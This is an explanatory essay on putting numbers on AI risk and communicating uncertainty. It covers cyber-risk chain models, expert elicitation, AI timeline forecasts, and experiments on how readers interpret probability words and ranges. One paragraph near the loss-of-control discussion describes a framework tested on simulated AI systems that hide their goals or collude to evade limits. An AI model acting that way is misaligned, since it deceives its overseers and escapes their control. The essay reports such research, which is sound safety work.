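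AI also changes quickly, and attackers adapt to new defences. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), this soon makes cyber risk models built on past data obsolete. Readers who see a figure such as "3.2%" may also assume that somebody measured it.

The history of nuclear power, which SaferAI recounts in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, gives supporters of numerical estimates a good reply. In 1975 American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such faults, so the study was useful even though its numbers were poor.

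Sceptics can answer that engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and that attackers, unlike equipment, can adapt. They can also question how well events can test an estimate of a rare disaster. If one assessor puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, a decade without a disaster has about a 90% chance if the first is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so it would only slightly favour the lower estimate. Events can test intermediate claims much sooner, such as how many attacks criminals attempt and how often they get into a network.

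### The probability of what?

A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rains on 40% of similar days or that it will rain for 40% of the day. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability has no clear meaning until the forecaster defines the event.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a serious harm in any one interaction, and people have 10 million independent interactions with it. The chance of at least one harm is

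1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

If an AI system has a 0.00001% chance of causing harm in each interaction, and the interactions are independent, its chance of causing harm at least once is about 63% over 10 million interactions and more than 99% over 50 million. A company could truthfully report either the chance per interaction or the chance over all interactions.

The calculation depends on the interactions being independent. If a single software flaw tends to cause harms in batches of 100, the average number of harms stays the same, but the chance of any harm in 10 million interactions falls to about 1%. When harm did occur, there would be about 100 cases of it, so the average and the chance of at least one harm are both worth reporting.

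The probability also depends on the period covered. A constant annual risk of 1% amounts to almost 10% over a decade. An assessor therefore has to state what counts as harm, how severe it must be, how many people or interactions the estimate covers, and over what period. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions, which would make it harder for a company to pick the most flattering definition.

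### Multiplying along a chain

SaferAI's method breaks a disaster into parts that are easier to estimate. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages of an attack and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who do not use AI, from past incidents and expert review.
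4. Choose AI tests whose scores indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges.

The underlying formula is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

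The probability of success is the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the second given success in the first, and so on.

The table applies this to the power grid, with invented figures. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 25–100 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 10–40% |
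| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 10% | 5–20% |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 10% | 5–20% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.1 blackouts a year, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one. Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.006 and multiplying all the high ones gives 1.6, a 256-fold range, even though each of the four input ranges is modest.

That range is too wide if the four errors are independent, because the experts are unlikely to be too low on everything. Each estimate could be out by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, they combine much as the two errors in CBO's fan chart do:

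log(total factor) = √(4 × (log 2)²) = 2 log 2

The total factor is therefore 4, so the estimated rate of blackouts ranges from 0.025 to 0.4 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year ranges from about 2.5% to 33%. But one mistake could affect all four estimates, for instance if the experts misjudged how much AI helps unskilled attackers. In the extreme case, the errors move together completely, and the chance ranges from 0.6% to 80%.

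*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two it appeared to lower the risk, partly because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and a language model simulating five security experts estimated the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

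SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents. The models also assume that defences stay the same, treat most quantities as independent and probably understate the rarest, largest losses. In one small check, the team gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch gross errors, but it doesn't show that the estimates they accept are accurate.

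A rough estimate can still support a decision. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used SaferAI's approach to estimate that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyber attacks. They assumed global cyber damage of $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result scales with that figure, so the interval implies a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low end is far above the $1 billion they used as a benchmark.

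However, that interval covers only the starting figure. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, and they did not subtract the benefits of AI for defenders. They also compared a year's total of mostly small attacks with a benchmark from California's law that applies to a single incident. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

### Asking experts

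When records are scarce, most inputs to a risk model have to come from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

SaferAI follows a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers separately, and the organisers combine the revised answers. As in the IPCC's guidance, working alone first limits the group's influence on each answer, and asking for a range is meant to reduce overconfidence.

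The procedure does not remove human error. An expert who disagrees with most of the group should usually give a wider range, but in the cyber study some of the nine experts did this much more consistently than others. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Each scenario also takes about eight weeks and costs about $10,000.

How experts' estimates are combined can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is about 26%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 9%. Either figure would hide the disagreement, as Obama's "50–50" did before the bin Laden raid.

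A critic who commented on SaferAI's post would prefer to ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. A chain of fixed quantities may leave out important reactions, such as criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack or companies spending more on defence. The critic also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree with the model, so using it hides their uncertainty. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked about the total. A chain also shows which stage contributes most to the risk. SaferAI hopes to try both approaches but has not yet compared them.

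### What forecasting panels have got right and wrong

Forecasting panels work best on questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. The organisers define the event and decide how they will judge whether it has happened. Participants give probabilities, often revising them after reading one another's reasons, and the organisers publish a combined forecast that they can score later.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Those forecasts cannot be scored yet, but both groups underestimated near-term AI progress on several tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the Olympiad's gold-medal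 standard by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

These misses are a reason to distrust the panel's judgment of how fast AI improves, but a weaker reason to distrust its estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on how people would use and control very capable AI.

Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. One version implied that AI would by then succeed about half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. The length of task that AI could handle was growing perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without the large jump that the arguments suggested.

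### How stable are forecasts of AI progress?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the date by which one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to automate coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said that better modelling and evidence made them "somewhat more confident". Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

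The table shows these forecasts alongside those that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil gave in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
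| August | Kokotajlo | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November | All the update's authors | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| 27 November | Kokotajlo | Rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| 27 November | Erdil | Rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
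| 27 November | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The dates "2027" and "2040" refer to different events, though a headline could set them against each other. On the question both men answered, their probabilities differ by a factor of at least two and a half, but Patel reports that they did not consider the gap huge. A government would probably want to prepare for an outcome this serious whether its probability was 20% or 50%.

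The November revision relied heavily on one estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share were 80% across that range, its own contribution could be a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.5 times, so new measurements could move the forecast again.

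A large revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was poor. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something surprising, but nobody should be able to predict the direction beforehand. All three of the group's updates in 2026 moved towards earlier dates, which might mean that the group had been reacting too slowly. But if each update were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

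Erdil seems to have revised his view too. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. Researchers who work with the same colleagues and data can also disagree. According to Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he and another researcher at that institute differed by factors of two or three on when AI would reach key milestones. An official document that quotes such a forecast should therefore state when it was made and exactly which event it covers, and preferably include a second forecast from someone who disagrees.

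### Other ways to express the doubt

Assessors who distrust a single figure can give a range. Murray and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed standard bands, each covering a wide range of probabilities. An assessor might place a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 without having to decide whether it is 0.3% or 0.4%. Officials could still compare risks in different bands and use the bands in rough calculations.

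Wilson and colleagues would also grade the strength of the knowledge behind such a range. They report some consensus among risk scientists that pairing a range with a grade is more informative and easier to justify than giving probabilities with other kinds of uncertainty statement. They recommend criteria that Roger Flage and Terje Aven published in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree and scientists understand the processes involved. It is weak if even one of these conditions clearly fails. By that standard, the forecasts of AI progress in the table all rest on weak knowledge, because experts disagree. Most estimates of severe AI risk would probably get the same grade, so officials would learn more from the reasons for the grade than from the grade itself.

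Developers can also present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers then state how confident they are in the argument. High confidence is hard to justify when a case depends on many claims all being true. If there are ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each claim would need a probability of about 99.5%.

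The possibility that a safety argument is flawed can also add more risk than the argument's own estimate. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance of disaster. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the stated figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in a 2010 paper about extremely improbable risks.

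Scenarios let assessors describe how a disaster might happen without estimating its probability, but vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Eli Lifland accepted in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that many of the details in his group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), were fairly unlikely. Some readers also treated the scenario's title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

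Loss of control is the hardest risk to put into numbers, because researchers cannot safely let it happen to measure it, and no version of it existed before AI to serve as a baseline. SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach for this risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score meant to give early warning, tested on simulated failures such as AI systems hiding their goals or working together to evade limits. Such a score might show that one model is more dangerous than another. To turn it into a probability, assessors would also need to know how often the simulated conditions occur in real use, and how often a failure under those conditions would lead to lasting harm.

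## Do readers understand the words and numbers as intended?

By the 1970s, researchers had tested whether professional readers of intelligence understood probability phrases as intended. They gave 23 NATO officers, ranking as high as lieutenant general, sentences that differed only in the phrase expressing probability, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and asked what percentage each one conveyed. The officers largely agreed about "better than even", but their answers for many other phrases varied widely. They evidently did not use Sherman Kent's scale, although they knew it.

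Colleagues can misread each other too. One intelligence analyst wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week", by which he meant a 30% chance. Another analyst, who had helped him prepare the text, put the chance at 80%. Both thought they agreed until someone asked.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a larger American survey from the Cold War that compared answers from 240 intelligence analysts with those from 63 policy officers who received intelligence at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He treated a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this standard, but "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not. Answers for "serious possibility", the phrase that had embarrassed Kent, ranged from about 25% to 95%.

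The policy officers usually gave lower figures than the analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. That gap is modest, but Dhami warns that such errors can compound when one agency relies on another's reports. Wark ran the survey informally and acknowledged that supervisors or colleagues could have influenced some answers.

### How the public reads the IPCC's terms

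The best-known experiments concern climate science. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the 2007 assessment and, for each one, gave the probability they thought the authors intended, with a lowest and highest value. Some saw no definitions, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the number beside the word. Even volunteers who could consult the table gave answers well outside the official bands. Printing the number in the sentence brought answers closer to the definitions and narrowed readers' ranges.

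*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger test that Budescu and his colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. One group could see the IPCC's table, while the other saw the number with each term. In all 25 samples, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, when the IPCC meant more than 90%. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, when the IPCC's maximum is 10%.

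Adding the number roughly doubled the share of answers inside the official band for the two most extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The gains were smaller for "unlikely" and "likely", where the share stayed between 37% and 48% with or without the number.

Printing the number in the sentence helps, but about two-thirds of answers for the extreme terms were still wrong. Some of these may not be misunderstandings. Readers asked what the authors meant may answer with what they themselves believe, and Americans' interpretations did vary with their ideology and their views on climate change. The averages also overstate the typical reader's error. An estimate of a 5% chance can be too low by at most 5 points but too high by as many as 95, so a few careless answers pull the average towards the middle.

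Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions, and varied more, than British readers' interpretations. In the 2014 experiment, printing the number with each term made readers' interpretations more similar across languages. This finding is useful to the United Nations panel on AI, which writes for every member state.

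An alternative is to change the definitions to match how readers already interpret the terms. Budescu and his colleagues used everyday interpretations from their American sample to calculate new boundaries for the four terms, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain comes from the wider bands for the extreme terms, which include more answers but give a minister less information. Budescu recommends also printing a range, which authors could narrow when their evidence allows.

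### Is the word necessary?

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, then tried the same approach with intelligence scales. They showed 924 people the American terms in four formats, and again readers came closest to the official meaning when the numbers followed the words in brackets.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected to part of Wintle and colleagues' scoring. A reader who answers "45% to 55%" for a band of 40% to 60% has understood it, but the overlap measure gave that answer only half credit. Rescoring the answers raised agreement overall, and brackets still had an advantage.

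A further experiment, which Mandel and Irwin cite, added a group that saw numbers without words. The researchers showed 1,202 North Americans NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants then read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. Of those who saw only the word, 40% gave a best estimate inside the official band. The figure was 69% both for those who saw the word with the range and for those who saw only the range, so adding the word to the range did not improve readers' grasp of the probability.

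Participants could reopen the scale before answering, and about half did. Those who had only the word did better if they reopened the scale, but still did worse than people who had the numbers in front of them. An agency therefore can't rely on a table at the front of a report, even if readers consult it.

The median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. Many of the people who answered 50% probably meant that they didn't know. Participants who saw only words gave that answer at least six times as often as those who saw only numbers. When the researchers excluded the 50% answers, both medians moved inside the official bands. About one in nine participants in the words-only group answered within a point of 50% and gave a range with little or no width, which suggests that they did not translate the word into a probability.

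### What "unlikely" implies about the experts

A term can convey the right probability and still mislead. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 members of the British public. The experiments compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility", which readers take to mean a similar probability.

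The two kinds of phrase direct readers' attention differently. In an experiment with 481 people, participants completed a sentence about a flood. When it began "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 97% chose a reason why the area would stay dry, compared with 20% when it began "There is a small possibility". Participants also imagined a scientist using one of the phrases in a discussion with colleagues. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist was disagreeing with the colleagues, as did 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

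Juanchich and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary conversation, where people often say "unlikely" to contradict somebody. "Unlikely" also brings more extreme outcomes to mind. When participants looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose a rise that was "unlikely", 60% picked one that no model had produced. Only 11% did so when the phrase was "a small possibility".

In another experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about warming of 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

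| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The size of the effect depends on the subject. The two wordings produced averages 1.17 standard deviations apart, a very large difference, for a headline about rising temperatures in Australia, but only 0.21 apart for one about falling rainfall in Africa. The effect also shrank or disappeared when a projection was higher than readers already expected.

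Positive wording names the event and describes its probability as small, as in "a low probability of severe drought". Replacing "unlikely" with "the likelihood is low" does not work as well, because readers still think of reasons why the event won't happen. Calling the opposite outcome "likely" doesn't solve the problem either, as the last row of the table shows.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording for small probabilities that rest on good evidence. But such wording draws readers' attention to the event, which is unhelpful when the assessor wants them to dismiss a poorly supported claim. The researchers accept that negative terms suit that purpose. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers do the reverse.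 Switching from negative to positive wording may therefore just change the implied advice from ignoring the risk to acting on it.

When experts disagree, readers who see "a small probability" may think a forecast has more support than it does. The NCSC called fully automated, advanced cyber attacks "unlikely". It could have avoided that negative word by writing "a 25% to 35% chance", but readers would still have needed a separate sentence on whether its experts agreed.

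### When confidence lowers the probability

Official scales separate likelihood from confidence, but readers tend to merge them. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) tested this in two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624.

Suppose an analyst calls an attack "likely" and the reader takes this to mean 70%. If the analyst also reports low confidence, the reader should consider a wider range of values plausible, such as 45% to 90%. Low confidence should not, by itself, lower the reader's estimate from 70% to 55%. Yet confidence terms changed participants' central estimates more than they changed the width of their ranges. Both the analysts and the non-experts made this mistake.

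About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts also gave incoherent translations of "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks separated the questions about their best estimate from those about their range. Most people in both groups considered numbers more informative than words. Most non-experts also preferred numbers, but the analysts split about evenly.

Describing the parts of confidence separately may work better than using a single label. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. For the invented power-grid attack, an assessor might write that the estimate rests on one set of tests, that reasonable estimates run from 5% to 40%, and that a trial next month could change it substantially. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, national security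 professionals responded differently to each part, and people with little forecasting experience could consistently tell the parts apart. This suggests that readers are not solely to blame for the confusion over "low confidence".

Readers also have to work out which claim a confidence label covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* cites a sentence from the IPCC's 2014 summary, which says that the exact temperatures that would trigger climate tipping points are uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with warming. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", and the writer could not tell whether the label covered both statements or only the second. This is one commentator's reading rather than an experiment, but giving each statement its own label would remove the ambiguity.

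### Very small probabilities

Readers misunderstand probability words most near the bottom of the scale, where severe risks often lie. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to interpret terms from the British yardstick. The participants judged how likely it was that various people belonged to an insurgent group, without seeing the official definitions.

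| British term | Middle of the official range | Median interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

Most of the terms worked well, but the median answer for "remote chance" was 12 times the intended figure. It was also three times the median for "highly unlikely", which is supposed to mean something more probable. Individual answers for "remote chance" ran from 5% to 65%. The participants were Dutch officers, not native English speakers, so British officials might do better. But allies share intelligence in English, and many of its readers aren't native speakers either.

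Even a reader who knows the official definition of a probability term learns little from it about a very small probability. The superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. Both are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, although the second is about eight times the first.

Frequencies such as "4 in 1,000" can express such differences, and many people find them easier to picture than decimal percentages. They are easiest to compare when the second number stays the same, because comparing "1 in 250" with "1 in 33" takes more arithmetic than comparing "4 in 1,000" with "30 in 1,000". For an event that can happen only once, the assessor also has to say what the 1,000 cases are.

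Adding a word to a frequency can make readers' estimates less accurate. In 2016 Knapp, Gardner and Woolf tested descriptions of the risks of a cancer treatment. Some people saw only a frequency, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others saw it with a word, such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word did so by far more. In the NATO experiment, however, the added word did no harm. The results may differ because "common" suggests something much more frequent than 1 in 10, while "likely" roughly fits 60–90%. Agencies that print both should check that the word and the number suggest similar probabilities to readers.

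### Ranges, symbols and graphs

A numerical range can be so easy to read that people overlook the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment with about 2,300 people. Among those who read about a present-day statistic, a verbal statement of uncertainty made the figure seem 0.58 standard deviations less certain than a numerical statement did. People who saw the numerical statement considered the figure no more uncertain than people who saw no statement of uncertainty did. The gap between words and numbers was smaller for statements about the future.

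Readers can also misinterpret the width of a range. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people regarded climate scientists' wide intervals as less certain than narrow ones, although a wide interval is more likely to contain the true value. An assessor who widens a range to be safe may therefore seem less sure that it is correct.

Readers can also misread symbols. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reports on a focus group about a table of sources of uncertainty, which used plus and minus signs to show whether each source made the estimate too high or too low. The least specialised readers found the table confusing and thought the signs cancelled each other out. A large plus and a small minus do not cancel out, so this mistake could hide a serious bias.

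Dhami and colleagues showed their Dutch participants lines that varied in darkness or thickness in place of words. Without instructions, 81% took darker lines to mean a higher probability, and 93% took thicker lines to mean the same. On a measure of how closely each person's estimates followed the intended probabilities, where 1 is a perfect score, words averaged 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. When an item appeared twice, participants repeated their first answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Words were significantly better than thickness on both measures but not significantly better than darkness.

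These graphs lacked a numerical scale, which is a severe handicap. The results suggest that shading alone is a poor substitute for a number, but they do not show that officials would misread the chance of a budget deficit from the shaded bands of a fan chart, which has a scale.

### Officials, the public and AI

Most of the large experiments tested members of the public. Officials took part in the NATO test, Wark's survey and the Dutch study, and some of Irwin and Mandel's participants were analysts. Many of these officials and analysts produce intelligence rather than act on it. Only Wark's 63 policy officers closely resemble the staff who would brief a minister on AI, and they answered the survey decades ago. Juanchich and colleagues say their findings still need testing on policymakers.

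Professionals probably understand the terms better than the public does, since fewer of the analysts in Irwin and Mandel's study gave incoherent answers. But professionals make several of the same kinds of error, so their expertise is a weak reason to leave out the numbers.

None of these experiments used a statement about AI risk, and it is hard to predict how the results would apply to one. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which readers tended to assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a severe outcome. That could lead readers to overestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe described as "unlikely". But because "unlikely" is a negative word, it could also draw their attention to reasons the catastrophe won't happen. An AI safety institute could find out which effect is stronger by giving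 officials its draft findings in several formats and asking what probability each conveys.

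## Does the reporting format change political decisions?

A minister can read "a 25% to 35% chance" exactly as the assessors meant it and still do nothing. To learn how a format affects what people do, researchers have measured trust in official figures, support for military action and how people divide aid money. Most of the choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and real political decisions can't be rerun with a different format.

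### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Many scientists and officials worry that the public will trust them less if they admit what they do not know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Both groups then rated their trust on seven-point scales.

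| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, the small drop in trust among people shown a range could have been due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

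This comparison of numbers with words is confounded, because only readers who saw the range learned how large the uncertainty was. Someone who learns only that a figure may be wrong has good reason to trust it less than someone who learns that it may be wrong by about 5%.

The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject that divides the British public. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures and the responsible civil servants less than others did, but the two groups reacted similarly to the statements of uncertainty. The fifth took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article on the labour market saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they did not trust it or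 the statisticians measurably less.

These results weaken the argument that an agency must hide its uncertainty to keep the public's trust. But they concern statistics about the present, and an agency that forecasts an AI disaster might get a different reaction. In the second experiment, doubling or halving the width of the original range did not significantly change how uncertain readers thought the number was. Readers noticed the range but seem to have made little use of its width.

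### Officials who saw numbers were sometimes more cautious

American intelligence agencies have justified expressing probabilities in words by saying that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If numbers do create an illusion of rigour, officials who see them should be more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers ranked around colonel or lieutenant colonel.

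The officials read about an invented military decision and rated on seven-point scales how much they supported acting and how much they supported waiting. Some saw probabilities in words, and others saw the equivalent percentages, such as 65% for "likely". Among the 199 officials who considered a hostage rescue, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

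The other 208 officials considered the rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, with favourable, neutral or unfavourable odds. Overall, numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting. Of the nine combinations of scenario and odds, only the rescue with neutral odds showed a significant drop. If numbers had no effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time. But the group of 199 had considered the same rescue with the same odds, so the effect on that decision is probably real. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers reduced support for acting by an average of 0.45 points.

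These findings are strong evidence against the illusion of rigour, since numbers did not consistently raise support for action in any scenario. They are weaker evidence that numbers make officials cautious in general. Readers may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, in which case the percentage made them more cautious by correcting a misreading. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that caution is not always right, because some operations are worth the risk.

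When participants estimated probabilities themselves, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases. The difference was greatest among the least accurate participants.

A larger survey suggests that expressing probabilities in words offers little protection against overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Some officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Friedman also asked each official one of two opposite questions, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should have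 added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official who is asked only "Could AI cause this disaster?" may therefore give a higher probability than one who also has to consider how it might not.

Before answering, some of the officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, where lower is better. That is a useful gain, but both groups still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, probably because they had time, colleagues and a subject they knew. These officials were giving quick answers to a survey, and ministers who skim a briefing between meetings are probably more like them than like the analysts.

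Officials may also see a confidence level next to a number. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people decide more cautiously when they see both.

### Do policymakers notice how wide an interval is?

A wide interval should persuade a reader less than a narrow one. Under Bayes' rule, with normal distributions, someone who learns a new result should move to

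new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate)

where *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of the old variance and the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a study then finds a rise of 6 points. If the study's standard error is also 1 point, *k* is 0.5 and the official should now expect 4 points. If the standard error is 3 points, *k* is only 0.1 and the official should expect 2.4. An official who ignores the interval would move equally far in both cases.

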